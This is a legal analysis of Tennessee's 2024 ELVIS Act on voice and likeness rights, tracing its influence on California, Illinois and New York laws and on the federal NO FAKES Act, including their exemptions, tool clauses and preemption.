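# How Tennessee's ELVIS Act influenced other state and federal laws on AI likeness and voice cloning

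## What the ELVIS Act says and how it became law

The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act of 2024 is a Tennessee statute that makes a person's voice, real or imitated, a form of property. Governor Bill Lee signed it on March 21 of that year, after songs with cloned voices of famous singers had alarmed the music business. Supporters have held it up as a model for other states and for Congress. The act amends a forty-year-old statute about using people's names and faces to sell things, though it is known as a law about artificial intelligence (AI).

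### The right of publicity and the 1984 statute

The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control certain uses of their name, image, voice or likeness. State law governs it in the United States, so its scope and duration vary by state. Courts first treated it as part of privacy law, then began to recognise it in the 1950s, and in 1977 the Supreme Court held that it was a separate right, as Rodgers recounts in *All Shook Up* (2025), a student note in the *Tennessee Law Review*'s online edition. Cases typically involve advertisements. After Bette Midler turned down Ford, the company ran its commercials with a Midler impersonator. Midler sued and won $400,000, as the law firm Phelps Dunbar notes in *The ELVIS Act Protects Artists' Voices but Creates Risks for Media Companies* (2024).

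A digital replica is a computer-generated copy of a real person's voice or appearance, realistic enough that people recognise the person. Replicas are awkward for publicity law because the voice or appearance is often the product itself, rather than a way to advertise something else. For example, someone might train software on a singer's recordings, have it sing a new song and put the song on a streaming service.

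Tennessee's law on the right of publicity began with Elvis Presley, who died in 1977. *Why Tennessee's ELVIS Act Is the King of Artificial Intelligence Protections*, by Fowler and Fowler, describes a federal case over unlicensed pewter statuettes of the singer. A district court held that Presley's right of publicity had passed to his estate, but an appeals court reversed. The appeals judges questioned how long such a right would last and whether the state could tax it, and noted that nobody can sue for defamation on behalf of the dead. The Tennessee legislature responded with the Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984, which created a post-mortem right of publicity, one that passes to a person's heirs or estate.

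The 1984 statute gave every individual a property right in their "name, photograph, or likeness". It did not mention voice, even though a singer was the reason for the law. A person violated it mainly by using someone's identity to advertise, sell merchandise or raise funds. Rodgers illustrates this limit with two cases. A music group that promoted its shows with the Beatles' likenesses lost in court, while a gossip website that ran an article about a local news anchor won. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who tracks these statutes state by state, concluded that the law was too narrow to cover AI-generated performances. But she also argued, in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk* (2024), that Tennessee's common law (law made by judges case by case) probably already protected voices.

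Other states protected voices by statute before Tennessee did. Rodgers lists Arkansas, California, Indiana, Nevada, New York, Oklahoma and Washington. So voice protection alone is weak evidence that a later law copied Tennessee's.

### From announcement to law

Lee announced the bill on January 10, 2024, at a Nashville recording studio packed with musicians. One of his reasons was economic. The Tennessee Governor's Office credited music with more than 61,000 jobs and $5.8 billion of the state's GDP in *Tennessee First in the Nation to Address AI Impact on Music Industry* (2024). The other reason was about ownership. After the signing, Lee told reporters that artists have "a uniqueness that is theirs and theirs alone" (Fortune, 2024).

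Lee said openly that he wanted other states to follow Tennessee. "We hope it will be a blueprint for the country," he said in January, according to The Daily Wire's *Tennessee Governor Bill Lee Proposes Legislation Targeting AI In Music Industry*, which cites USA Today. At the signing, in a Nashville honky-tonk, he said, "Tennessee should lead on this issue, and we are," according to the Recording Academy, which had lobbied for the bill alongside many other music groups.

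The House passed the bill 93–0 on March 4 and the Senate passed it 30–0 on March 7, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The law took effect on July 1. Legislators changed the bill before passing it, and two of their changes are important for what follows.

### The enacted text

The Tennessee General Assembly enacted the ELVIS Act as *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), which does not use the terms "artificial intelligence" or "digital replica".

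The ELVIS Act starts by adding voice to the list of things a person owns. It defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the sound contains "the actual voice or a simulation of the voice". The person doesn't have to be famous. Rodgers thinks the definition would cover a private citizen whose co-worker made a fake recording and passed it around the office, since colleagues would know the voice. A human mimic can also produce a "simulation", since the definition doesn't require a computer.

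The act keeps the old liability for advertising, merchandise and fundraising, and extends it to voice. It also adds a much broader provision. Anyone who "publishes, performs, distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available to the public" another person's voice or likeness can now be sued if they know that the person did not authorise the use. The plaintiff does not have to show that the defendant was selling anything. This provision covers a cloned song on a streaming service, and potentially the service as well.

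Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline ELVIS Act* (2024), Rothman's mark-up of the old statute against the new, shows that the legislature kept the 1984 definition of "likeness", which is "the use of an image of an individual for commercial purposes". A defendant who shared a picture with no commercial aim could therefore argue that it was not a likeness under the statute. The definition of voice has no such limit, so if that argument succeeds, the new liability is much wider for sounds than for pictures.

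The Act also keeps the old penalties. Courts can grant injunctions and award actual damages and the defendant's profits. Unauthorised use is also a Class A misdemeanor, which Rodgers reads as now covering the new kinds of conduct. The enacted text does not contain the $50,000 fines for offering a cloning service that Al-Sibai reported in *Experts Slam Tennessee's New Law Banning AI Impersonations*.

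The Act's tool clause applies to anyone who supplies software, or any other kind of technology or service, if its "primary purpose or function" is to produce the photograph, voice or likeness of a "particular, identifiable" person. It applies only if the supplier knows that making the photograph, voice or likeness available "was not authorized by the individual" (or by a parent, for a child, or by the heirs or executor of someone who has died).

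Some commentary quotes the bill as introduced instead of the enacted text. As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 2091* (2024) covered tools for "the production of an individual's photograph, voice, or likeness without authorization" and did not require any knowledge on the supplier's part. Rodgers quotes that wording as though it were the law. Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* (2024) and Phelps Dunbar both quote the enacted clause, but switch to the earlier wording about a paragraph later.

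The introduced wording could plausibly cover a general voice generator that can imitate anybody. The enacted words "particular, identifiable" better fit a model built to sound like one named singer. Both law firms thought it unclear what "primary purpose or function" means, and Phelps Dunbar could not tell whether the act would cover a tool with many functions. The amendment does not settle that question, but it seems to favor the narrower reading.

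The Act lets a company, such as a record label, sue if it has a contract for an artist's "exclusive personal services as a recording artist" or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings. The artist can still sue.

The right still lasts for ten years after a person's death, and then for as long as the heirs keep using it commercially, ending after two years of non-use. The Act broadened the definition of use to include the "commercial availability of a sound recording or audiovisual work" in which the person is identifiable. The heirs of a singer with a back catalogue therefore keep the right almost automatically while the records stay on sale. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *The ELVIS Act*, warned AI companies that such rights "may last forever in some cases".

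Last, the exemptions. The 1984 statute had a flat one for news, public affairs and sports. The introduced bill would have kept only that, and made it conditional on the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech. The enacted version has a longer list:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- portrayals of a person as themselves in a film or other audiovisual work, unless the work is meant to give, and does give, "the false impression that the work is an authentic recording"
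- fleeting or incidental uses
- advertisements for any of these

All of these uses, however, are exempt only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment".

### The objections and the defence

Rothman called adding voice to the law useful and uncontroversial, but objected to the other changes that came with it. At a panel in Nashville a few weeks after the signing, Rothman said that legislators had "rushed" the Act and that existing law already offered ways to stop voice cloning, according to Radio X's *Will Tennessee's New AI Voice Law Have Unintended Consequences* (2024).

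The most obvious complaint about the act is its breadth. Joseph Fishman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, gave the music magazine Billboard two examples, in remarks that Radio X carried: the lead singer of an Elvis tribute band, and Fishman himself sending a friend an unflattering photo of Presley that the estate disliked. The photo is the weaker example, because one friend is hardly "the public" and the old definition of likeness may protect the sender anyway. The tribute singer has a more serious problem. The voice is identifiable, the performance is public, and if the singer knows that the estate never agreed, every element of the new liability seems to be met, leaving only a First Amendment defence.

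Rothman's second criticism concerns the Act's exemptions. They apply only to speech that the First Amendment protects, which a state cannot punish anyway, so they seem to give defendants no protection they didn't already have. In Rothman's view, the exemptions effectively "don't exist" until a court rules on the particular use, and getting that ruling costs money. A newspaper could once rely on the wording of the statute, but now has to argue constitutional law.

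The film industry had raised the same concern earlier and more strongly. Ben Sheffner, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, told a Nashville television station that the bill would "absolutely chill" the making of films and shows about real people, a remark that Al-Sibai repeats. The legislature appears to have responded by adding the exemption for audiovisual works, which was not in the bill as introduced. The exemption helps biopics, but only as far as its opening phrase allows.

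Rothman also expected the ELVIS Act to conflict with federal copyright law. Section 114 of the Copyright Act protects a recording against copying but lets anyone record a soundalike, however close, which is why cover versions are legal (with a licence for the song itself). Copyright law also preempts, or displaces, state laws that create equivalent rights. If a singer sues someone under the ELVIS Act for imitating the voice on a song that person has licensed, the defendant could argue that Tennessee is forbidding what Congress chose to permit.

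Rothman also objects that the legislature left Tennessee publicity rights "freely assignable and licensable", even during a person's lifetime, so a young singer could in principle sign away their own voice. The new clauses may reduce this risk because they depend on whether the individual gave permission. Rothman found the statute unclear on this point and expected disputes between people and the companies that hold their rights.

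Supporters say the copyright gap is why the law is needed. Sarah Luppen Fowler and John Fowler call the Act "a gold standard" in a defence they wrote in a personal capacity. She is a lawyer at SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union that backed the bill, and he is an entertainment litigator. Their main example is a film producer who wants to use a famous recording without paying the fee. Until now the producer would hire an unknown to sing a cover, and audiences could usually tell. With AI the producer can have a version that nobody can tell from the original, and the artist and label get nothing. They argue that the artist and label need another form of protection because copyright will not help them.

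Both sides agree on what section 114 permits but disagree on whether its permission to imitate, which Congress wrote with human performers in mind, should extend to a machine that can imitate perfectly.

The Fowlers defend the case-by-case approach to exemptions that Rothman attacks. They accept that fixed exemptions are easier to apply, but argue that the technology changes quickly and that a judge who weighs each case can protect the press without giving cloners a loophole. Their argument is reasonable for a court deciding a hard case, but less reassuring for a tribute singer who has to pay for the litigation. The Fowlers expected litigation to reveal the drawbacks as well as the benefits.

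### What another legislature could copy

A general wish to protect voices from AI could have come from anywhere. Borrowing from Tennessee should show up in something more specific:

- a definition of voice that covers simulations and is silent on how anyone made them
- liability for knowingly making a voice or likeness available to the public, with no commercial purpose needed
- the tool clause, in either its introduced or its enacted wording
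- the label's right to sue
- a post-mortem right that continues while the person's recordings are on sale
- a list of exemptions that apply only as far as the First Amendment does

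## What later state laws took from Tennessee

Tennessee didn't inspire bills introduced before it acted, although legislators may have borrowed from the ELVIS Act when amending them later. If a law contains the Act's unusual phrases, its drafters probably copied them. If a sponsor, witness or committee analysis (the briefing legislative staff write before a hearing) mentions Tennessee, legislators at least knew about the Act. Timing, wording and citations can support different conclusions about the same law.

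Shared wording is the best evidence that later laws drew on Tennessee's, but a legislator working later in 2024 could have found the same provisions in a federal bill. Five members of the U.S. House introduced that bill on January 10, 2024, the day Lee announced his in Nashville, and it never passed. The U.S. Congress' *No AI FRAUD Act* (2024) would have made people liable for making an unauthorised replica public, with the same string of verbs as Tennessee's law, from "publishes" to "otherwise makes available". It also had a clause on technology whose "primary purpose or function" is to copy "particular, identified individuals", and it gave record labels a right to sue. It set damages of $50,000 for supplying a cloning service, which may be how that figure got into press reports about Tennessee.

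### California's contract law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on digital replicas on September 17, 2024, six months after Lee signed the ELVIS Act. One of them, AB 2602, is about contracts. Performers had been signing away rights to their simulated voices and faces in standard clauses. *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives an example of a clause that applied "throughout the universe and in perpetuity".

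Under AB 2602, a clause in a contract for someone's personal or professional services is unenforceable if all of the following are true:

- it allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person
- it lacks a "reasonably specific description" of how the other side will use the replica
- the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated clearly stated terms for the replica nor a union whose collective agreement deals with replicas

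A clause therefore stands if it is specific or if the performer has a lawyer. A vague clause also stands if the uses fit the terms of the contract and the basic character of the original recording. The law provides no damages. It cancels only the offending clause, and only for new performances recorded on or after January 1, 2025.

None of this resembles the ELVIS Act, and the bill's history also suggests a different origin. Assemblymember Kalra introduced AB 2602 on February 14, 2024, after Lee's announcement but before the Tennessee legislature had voted. It was his second attempt. Late in the 2023 session, he had replaced the contents of another bill, AB 459, with text that the Assembly committee called "substantially similar" to AB 2602.

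The idea came from the 2023 actors' strike, in which AI was a central issue. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, settled with the studios on terms that included consent to replicas and a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". It then sponsored AB 2602. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024) describes the bill as "building off the negotiated settlement of the strikes", notes that some of its amendments followed the wording of the union agreement, and does not mention Tennessee. The Joint Policy Committee (2024), an advertising industry group, also traced the requirement to that agreement. The Motion Picture Association complained that the bill tried to legislate on a subject of collective bargaining, but became neutral after legislators amended it.

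### California's law on replicas of the dead

AB 1836, the other law, is closer to Tennessee's. It lets heirs recover $10,000 or their actual damages, whichever is greater, from anyone who produces, distributes or makes available a digital replica of a dead person's voice or likeness in an expressive film, video or sound recording without the heirs' consent. The right lasts 70 years after death and covers only people whose identity had commercial value when they died, or because they died. Heirs cannot recover damages for anything that happened before they registered their claim with the state.

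The law is stricter than Tennessee's in one respect, since its replica provision does not require the defendant to know that the use was unauthorised. But a replica has to be "computer-generated" and "highly realistic", so the provision does not cover human impersonators.

California had its own reasons for such a law. In 1984, the same year as Tennessee, it created a post-mortem right after a court decision about Bela Lugosi's heirs, but the statute largely exempted films, songs and other expressive works. In 1999 Fred Astaire's widow, Robyn Astaire, and the Screen Actors Guild tried to narrow the exemption after she lost a lawsuit over dance lesson videos that used clips of her husband. One version of their bill would have required the heirs' permission to alter a dead celebrity's image with digital technology. Legislators removed that requirement after the film studios objected, according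 to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). AB 1836 revived the idea in 2024. SAG-AFTRA sponsored this bill too, and the committee noted that the union's 2023 agreement protected only the living.

The timing weakens any claim that Tennessee inspired California's AB 1836. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on January 16, 2024, six days after Governor Bill Lee announced the ELVIS Act and two months before he signed it. Rothman (2024), in *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead*, saw the bill as part of a "frenzy of states" responding to AI and especially to the recording industry's concerns. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) had no special exemptions for replicas and did not give record labels a right to sue.

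The Assembly committee's analysis for the April 16 hearing refers to Tennessee in passing, saying that "New York and Tennessee recently passed digital replica laws", and mentions two bills in Congress in the next sentence. But the analysis also sets out amendments that Bauer-Kahan had offered, and part of those amendments is Tennessee's exemption section with small changes.

Under Tennessee's law, a use that the First Amendment protects is "deemed a fair use and not a violation of an individual's right" if it falls on a list. The California amendment has the same wording, except that it says "an individual right". The five items on its list match Tennessee's, in the same order, including the exception for portrayals that give a "false impression".

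Most of the topics are standard examples of protected speech that a drafter could have found elsewhere. The phrase about fair use is harder to attribute to another source. Fair use is a copyright term that appears nowhere else in California's statute, and the No AI FRAUD Act contains neither the phrase nor the list. Lee had signed the ELVIS Act less than four weeks before the hearing. That act is the most likely source, although this isn't stated in the analysis.

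California then removed much of what it had borrowed. The phrase about fair use stayed in the bill for a week. The First Amendment condition stayed until the summer, when the Motion Picture Association objected that it "negates the benefit of the statutory exemptions", which is also Rothman's complaint about the Tennessee law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) records that Bauer-Kahan agreed to delete the condition and to rewrite the exemption for portrayals to cover documentaries and biographical works "including some degree of fictionalization". Unlike Tennessee's exemptions, the enacted California exemptions therefore apply without a separate First Amendment test, so filmmakers can rely on the wording of the statute.

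The wider dispute was whether the state may restrict such films at all. The Motion Picture Association argued that the state has no compelling interest in restricting creative works about dead people, who cannot be defamed or lose work. The Assembly committee relied on cases about video games. In one, the band No Doubt sued over lifelike avatars of its members, and a California court held that putting exact copies of real musicians into a fanciful game did not make the copies protected speech. The committee inferred that most lawsuits over realistic replicas would survive a First Amendment challenge, though it admitted that applying old doctrines to new technology was "at best, uncertain".

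The California Legislature added the record label's right to sue late in the bill's progress. The right was not in the April 25 version, and the Senate committee's summary for its July hearing doesn't mention it. The enacted version gives the right to companies with the same kinds of exclusive contract as in Tennessee, and describes them in almost the same words. *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law*, a summary by the law firm CDAS, likens this provision to the ELVIS Act.

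California's clause resembles Tennessee's, but it matches the federal bill's more closely, so Tennessee may not be its source. Unlike Tennessee's, the California and federal clauses both begin "In the case of an individual who performs music as a profession". California's clause also lets "that individual" sue, which is odd in a statute about the dead and suggests that someone copied it from a text about living singers without adapting it.

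### Living people in California

AB 1836 did not change the law for living performers, who still relied on section 3344 of the Civil Code, an older statute covering the use of a person's voice or likeness in products and advertising. State senator Angelique Ashby tried three times to extend that section to digital replicas. Her first bill stalled in committee in 2024, Newsom vetoed the second in 2025 because it required a consumer warning, and the third, SB 1111, became law on September 30, 2026.

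California's SB 1111 provides that a "voice or likeness includes a digital replica", according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026). The law still applies only to products, advertising and selling. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111 (Ashby)* (2026) is mostly about pornographic deepfakes, scams and impersonation, and the case for the bill had little to do with music. Legislators did not adopt Tennessee's broader liability for sharing a cloned voice, although they had had more than two years to consider it. A pending federal bill would preserve state causes of action that existed on January 2, 2025, according to Holland & Knight (2026), but the new law came after that date.

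### Illinois and New York

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed two bills on digital replicas in August 2024. Covington's *California Passes Digital Replica Legislation as Congress Considers Federal Approach* (2024) describes the contract rules in one of them, HB 4762, as "substantially similar" to those in California's AB 2602, so HB 4762 belongs with the laws that grew out of the labour dispute.

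Illinois's other law, HB 4875, is more like the ELVIS Act. It amends the state's Right of Publicity Act so that nobody may "knowingly distribute, transmit or make available to the general public" a recording that contains an unauthorised digital replica. The ban took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Route Fifty's *States move to protect recording artists from AI-generated likenesses*. Like Tennessee's provision, it requires knowledge and public distribution, and the reported wording doesn't require a commercial purpose. Artists and music companies can sue. Route Fifty places that right in HB 4762, but Covington describes HB 4762 as a contract law, so the right is more likely part of HB 4875.

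It is hard to say how much of Illinois's HB 4875 came from Tennessee. It resembles the ELVIS Act but may not derive from it. Its verbs are close to the ELVIS Act's, but they are equally close to the No AI FRAUD Act's. Illinois defines a digital replica as a "newly created, electronic representation" of a real person. Tennessee's act has no such definition, but an early version of AB 2602 had a similar one. Route Fifty presents the Illinois laws as following Tennessee's, but in the statement it quotes, the sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, spoke only of an "explosion of AI tools" and the need for guardrails.

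The ELVIS Act could not have influenced New York's law on digital replicas, which came first. According to the law firm Proskauer, the New York legislature passed a bill in its 2019–2020 session against certain unauthorised uses of a "digital replica" of a "deceased performer" that are likely to deceive the public. New York's law could have influenced California's, since the California Assembly committee named New York alongside Tennessee. New York's more recent law on synthetic performers requires disclosure in advertisements rather than giving people a right over their voices. The comparison below leaves out the laws that Arkansas (HB 1071) and Montana (HB 513) passed in 2025.

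| State and law | Date | Whom it protects | Voice simulation | Non-commercial use | Tool clause | Label's right to sue | Evidence of Tennessee's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Signed March 21, 2024 | Any individual, living or dead | Yes, by any method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Baseline |
| New York, S5959-D | 2019–2020 session | Dead performers | Digital replicas | Certain uses likely to deceive the public | None reported | None reported | None: it came first |
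| California, AB 2602 | Signed September 17, 2024 | People contracting to provide services | Digital replicas | Not applicable: contracts only | No | No | None: wording from the 2023 union agreement |
| California, AB 1836 | Signed September 17, 2024 | Dead people whose identity had commercial value | Digital replicas | Probably | No | Yes, for professional musicians | One citation; exemptions probably copied, then changed; label clause closer to the federal bill |
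| California, SB 1111 | Signed September 30, 2026 | Living people | Digital replicas | No | No | No | No shared wording |
| Illinois, HB 4875 | Signed August 2024 | Real individuals | Digital replicas | Apparently yes | None reported | Reported for music companies | Similar verbs, also found in the federal bill |

AB 1836's new replica provision probably doesn't require a commercial purpose, but the drafting leaves room for dispute. The provision doesn't mention commercial purpose, yet legislators left in an older subdivision that limits liability under the whole section to products, merchandise and advertising. A defendant could argue that the old limit still applies. A court would probably resist that argument, since it would leave the new provision with very little effect.

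### One free song under three laws

Suppose a developer releases an app whose only function is to imitate a particular living singer. A fan writes a song, has the app sing it and posts the result online, where anyone can hear it for free. The singer never agreed to the app or the song, and both the fan and the developer know it.

In Tennessee, the singer has a strong claim against both the fan and the developer. The fan knowingly made the singer's voice available to the public, and it doesn't matter that the fan earned nothing. The developer supplied a tool whose primary function is to produce an identifiable person's voice, but would have a much better defence if the app could imitate anybody. The singer's label can bring either claim. The fan could still argue that the First Amendment protects the song or that federal copyright law permits soundalikes.

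The fan is probably liable in Illinois too, for knowingly making available to the general public a recording that contains an unauthorised replica. The developer's liability there is less clear, because the reported ban applies to distributing recordings and doesn't mention tools.

In California the fan probably owes the singer nothing. AB 1836 doesn't apply because the singer is alive, and AB 2602 doesn't apply because the fan and the singer have no contract. That leaves section 3344, but even after SB 1111 takes effect, which should be on January 1, 2027, the singer would have to show that the fan used the voice in a product or to sell something. Advertisements on the website wouldn't be enough to show this, because under the statute a use doesn't need consent "solely because" it appears alongside paid advertising.

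The developer faces more legal risk if the app is paid, since an app sold with the singer's cloned voice in it looks a lot like a product that uses the voice. The singer could then bring an ordinary publicity claim without relying on a tool clause.

If the singer had died the year before, the answer in California would probably change. Once the heirs had registered, they could claim at least $10,000 from the fan under AB 1836, and the label could also sue. Bauer-Kahan had presented the bill as a way to give dead performers the protection that living ones already had, but when a song is free, it gives dead performers more protection than living ones.

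## The ELVIS Act in the debate over a federal law

A singer in Tennessee can sue a fan who posts a free song in the singer's cloned voice, while a living singer in California probably can't. The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe), a bill before the U.S. Senate, would give both the same federal right. Its lead sponsors are Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

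The senators published a draft of the NO FAKES Act about three months before Lee announced the ELVIS Act, but some supporters describe the bill as a national version of Tennessee's law. Bart Herbison, who runs the Nashville Songwriters Association International, said that the bill "emulates the ELVIS ACT" in a statement included in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026).

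### What Congress had first

Blackburn, Coons, Thom Tillis and Amy Klobuchar released that draft on October 12, 2023, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Tillis, Klobuchar Announce Draft Of Bill To Protect Voice* (2023). The draft, U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2023* (2023), would have given everyone a property right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Anyone who knowingly made an unauthorised replica public would have been liable, even if they earned nothing from it. A record label with an exclusive contract for an artist's services could also have sued.

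So Congress can't have taken any of those ideas from the ELVIS Act. In *Draft Digital Replica Bill Risks Living Performers' Rights over AI-Generated Replacements*, Rothman thought the draft made most sense as a response to record labels' worry that AI songs might replace their releases.

Tennessee may have borrowed wording from the senators' federal draft. When its legislators expanded the ELVIS Act's list of exemptions, they added comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, which the federal draft lists in the same order. Those categories are fairly standard, so the match only suggests borrowing.

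Representative Maria Salazar circulated a draft of the No AI FRAUD Act, the House bill, on January 9, 2024, the day before Lee's announcement, as Rothman (2024) notes in *House's Draft AI Bill Risks Loss of Control over Our Own Voices*. It had a tool clause, which the senators' draft lacked. Its post-mortem right lasted ten years and then ended after two years of non-use, which was already the rule in Tennessee, so the House drafters may have been working from Tennessee's old statute before the new one existed. Rothman thought the House bill would make fake replicas more likely, despite its drafters' good intentions. It made the rights "freely transferable", so people could sign away their own voices.

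### What Congress may have taken from Tennessee

The senators formally introduced their bill on July 31, 2024, four months after Lee signed the ELVIS Act. U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2024* (2024) exempts portrayals of real people in documentaries and biographical works, unless the replica gives "the false impression that the work is an authentic" recording or film in which the person took part. The ELVIS Act has nearly the same exception, but the 2023 draft and the House bill don't. Film and music groups lobbied over both the ELVIS Act and the Senate bill, so the phrase could have come from one of those groups rather than from the ELVIS Act.

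A change that the Senate Judiciary Committee made in June 2026 is better evidence. Under the bill, heirs who want to keep the federal right beyond ten years have to show that they are still using the dead person's voice or likeness. The committee added a sentence under which the "commercial availability of a sound recording or audiovisual work" counts as use, as long as the person is readily identifiable in it. That phrase is in the ELVIS Act, but not in the bill that the senators introduced in May or in the earlier federal versions. The committee's drafters probably took it from Tennessee.

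| Provision | Earliest federal version | Could it come from the ELVIS Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Property right covering voice replicas | October 2023 draft | No |
| Liability without a commercial purpose | October 2023 draft | No |
| Label's right to sue | October 2023 draft | No |
| Tool clause | House bill, January 2024; direct liability in the Senate bill, April 2025 | Unlikely for the idea, possible for the Senate's later change |
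| "False impression" exception | July 2024 bill | Yes, or from a shared lobbying draft |
| Records on sale count as use | Committee text, June 2026 | Very probably |

Another important part of the federal bill came from the actors' union. Since 2024 the bill has required a licence to contain a "reasonably specific description" of how the licensee will use the replica. The 2023 strike settlement and California's AB 2602 use the same phrase.

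### How the 2026 bill works

The current version of the NO FAKES Act is S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House. The text the committee approved, U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), is the one that matters.

The federal bill would give everyone, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. Unlike in Tennessee, nobody could sell it outright while alive, and the committee added that creditors couldn't take it in a bankruptcy. A living adult could license it in writing for up to ten years at a time. For a child, the limit would be five years, and a court would have to approve. A union agreement that covers replicas could replace these licensing rules.

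The right would last ten years after death, and heirs could renew it for five years at a time if they registered with the Copyright Office and showed continued use. It would end 70 years after death in any case, a limit that Tennessee law does not have.

Elvis Presley, for example, died in 1977, so the initial ten years ran out long ago, and it was unclear how the bill introduced in May would have treated him. The committee's text lets the heirs of people who died at least ten years before enactment register until 90 days after the law takes effect. Presley's records are still on sale, so his estate could presumably register, and the federal right would then last until 2047 if the estate kept renewing it.

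The federal bill would hold people liable for making a replica available to the public without authorisation if they know it is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out. The 2023 and 2024 versions also covered people who only produced a replica. The sponsors dropped that provision in 2025, although some summaries of the 2026 bill still mention it.

Like the ELVIS Act, the federal bill can apply to a song released for free. But a federal "digital replica" has to be computer-generated and highly realistic, so the bill doesn't cover tribute singers, whom critics worry the ELVIS Act could cover. The committee also protected people who create a voice or face that resembles a real person's purely by coincidence, if the real person isn't publicly known or the voice or likeness has no commercial value.

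**Tools.** In the 2024 bill, tools appeared only in a safe harbour, a rule that shields someone from liability. Makers of cloning tools lost the shield in certain cases, but the bill did not make supplying a tool a violation in itself. U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025) did, a year after Tennessee, and the 2026 bill keeps that change. A supplier is liable if the product meets any one of these tests:

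- its main design purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people
- it has little other commercial use
- its supplier markets it for that purpose

The wording of this test closely follows the ban on tools for breaking copy protection in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, not the ELVIS Act. The test goes further than Tennessee's in one respect. A company that sells a general voice generator but advertises it as a way to clone a particular singer could be liable under the marketing test, but might escape liability under the ELVIS Act because cloning that singer isn't the product's primary purpose. However, the federal bill expressly protects suppliers of general tools from liability for replicas their customers make, which the ELVIS Act doesn't.

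The ELVIS Act has no notice and takedown procedure, so a platform that knows a voice is unauthorised and keeps it up risks liability. Under the federal bill, a site built around users' uploads becomes liable only after it receives a proper notice or a court order, or deliberately avoids receiving one. It then has to remove the material as soon as feasible, along with later uploads of the same file, which it can detect with a digital fingerprint, a code that identifies an exact copy.

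Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, would not protect them from claims under the bill, because section 230 has an exception for intellectual property laws and the bill's text classifies it as one. Rothman argued in 2023 that Congress could fix that problem by amending section 230, without creating a new right.

The main change in the 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act is a counter-notice modelled on the DMCA's, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Under earlier versions of the bill, someone who thought a platform had wrongly removed their video had little recourse except to sue the person who complained. Under the new version, they could send the platform a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake. The platform would forward it to the complainant and could restore the material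 after at least 14 days, unless the complainant had sued.

The procedure is harder for the person who posted the material than for the person who complained. A complainant can sign electronically, while the person who posted needs a physical signature witnessed by a notary. The platform also doesn't have to restore the material. The procedure applies when a provider "opts to replace" it, and a cautious provider might well choose not to.

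Under the federal bill, an individual would owe the greater of $5,000 per work or the victim's actual losses plus the profits from the unauthorised use. A company would owe at least $25,000, and a platform that made no good-faith effort to follow the rules could owe up to $750,000 per work. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000. The ELVIS Act sets no fixed sums like these, but it makes unauthorised use a crime, which the federal bill does not.

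**Exclusions.** The usual exclusions cover news, documentaries and biographical works, commentary, satire and parody, fleeting uses, and advertisements for any of these. Most don't depend on a separate First Amendment test, so they avoid the defect that Rothman saw in Tennessee's exclusions. But the exclusion for documentaries and biographical works does, because a film-maker who puts a cloned singer on a soundtrack can rely on it only if the First Amendment protects the use. This situation closely resembles the Fowlers' example of a producer who uses AI to avoid paying for a famous recording.

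The bill would make the fan in California liable for at least $5,000 for the free song if the fan knew that the singer hadn't agreed, and the singer's label could sue. A plaintiff who won would also recover legal fees from the fan, but a fan who won would recover them only if the lawsuit was in bad faith.

### Which state laws would survive

The 2023 draft and the House bill would not have preempted state law. A preemption clause first appeared in July 2024 and has been in every version since. The federal right would displace state claims over digital replicas "in an expressive work", such as a song or film, except for causes of action that existed on January 2, 2025.

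The senators chose that date five months in advance. They didn't explain the choice in the bill, but the date falls just after January 1, when many new state laws take effect, so legislatures had time to finish work on their 2024 bills. The original version set no cutoff for state claims against suppliers of cloning tools, but the 2025 version applied the same date to them.

The ELVIS Act took effect in July 2024 and would survive the federal bill. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, names it as an example of a law that the bill would not preempt. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, is slightly more cautious, saying the Act would "likely" fall within the bill's exception to preemption. This caution seems reasonable because the exception covers causes of action, not whole statutes, so a new claim added to the Act today might not qualify.

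California's AB 1836, Illinois's HB 4875 and New York's older law on dead performers should also survive, because all three were in force by the cutoff. California's AB 2602 is about contracts, so it hardly overlaps with the federal right.

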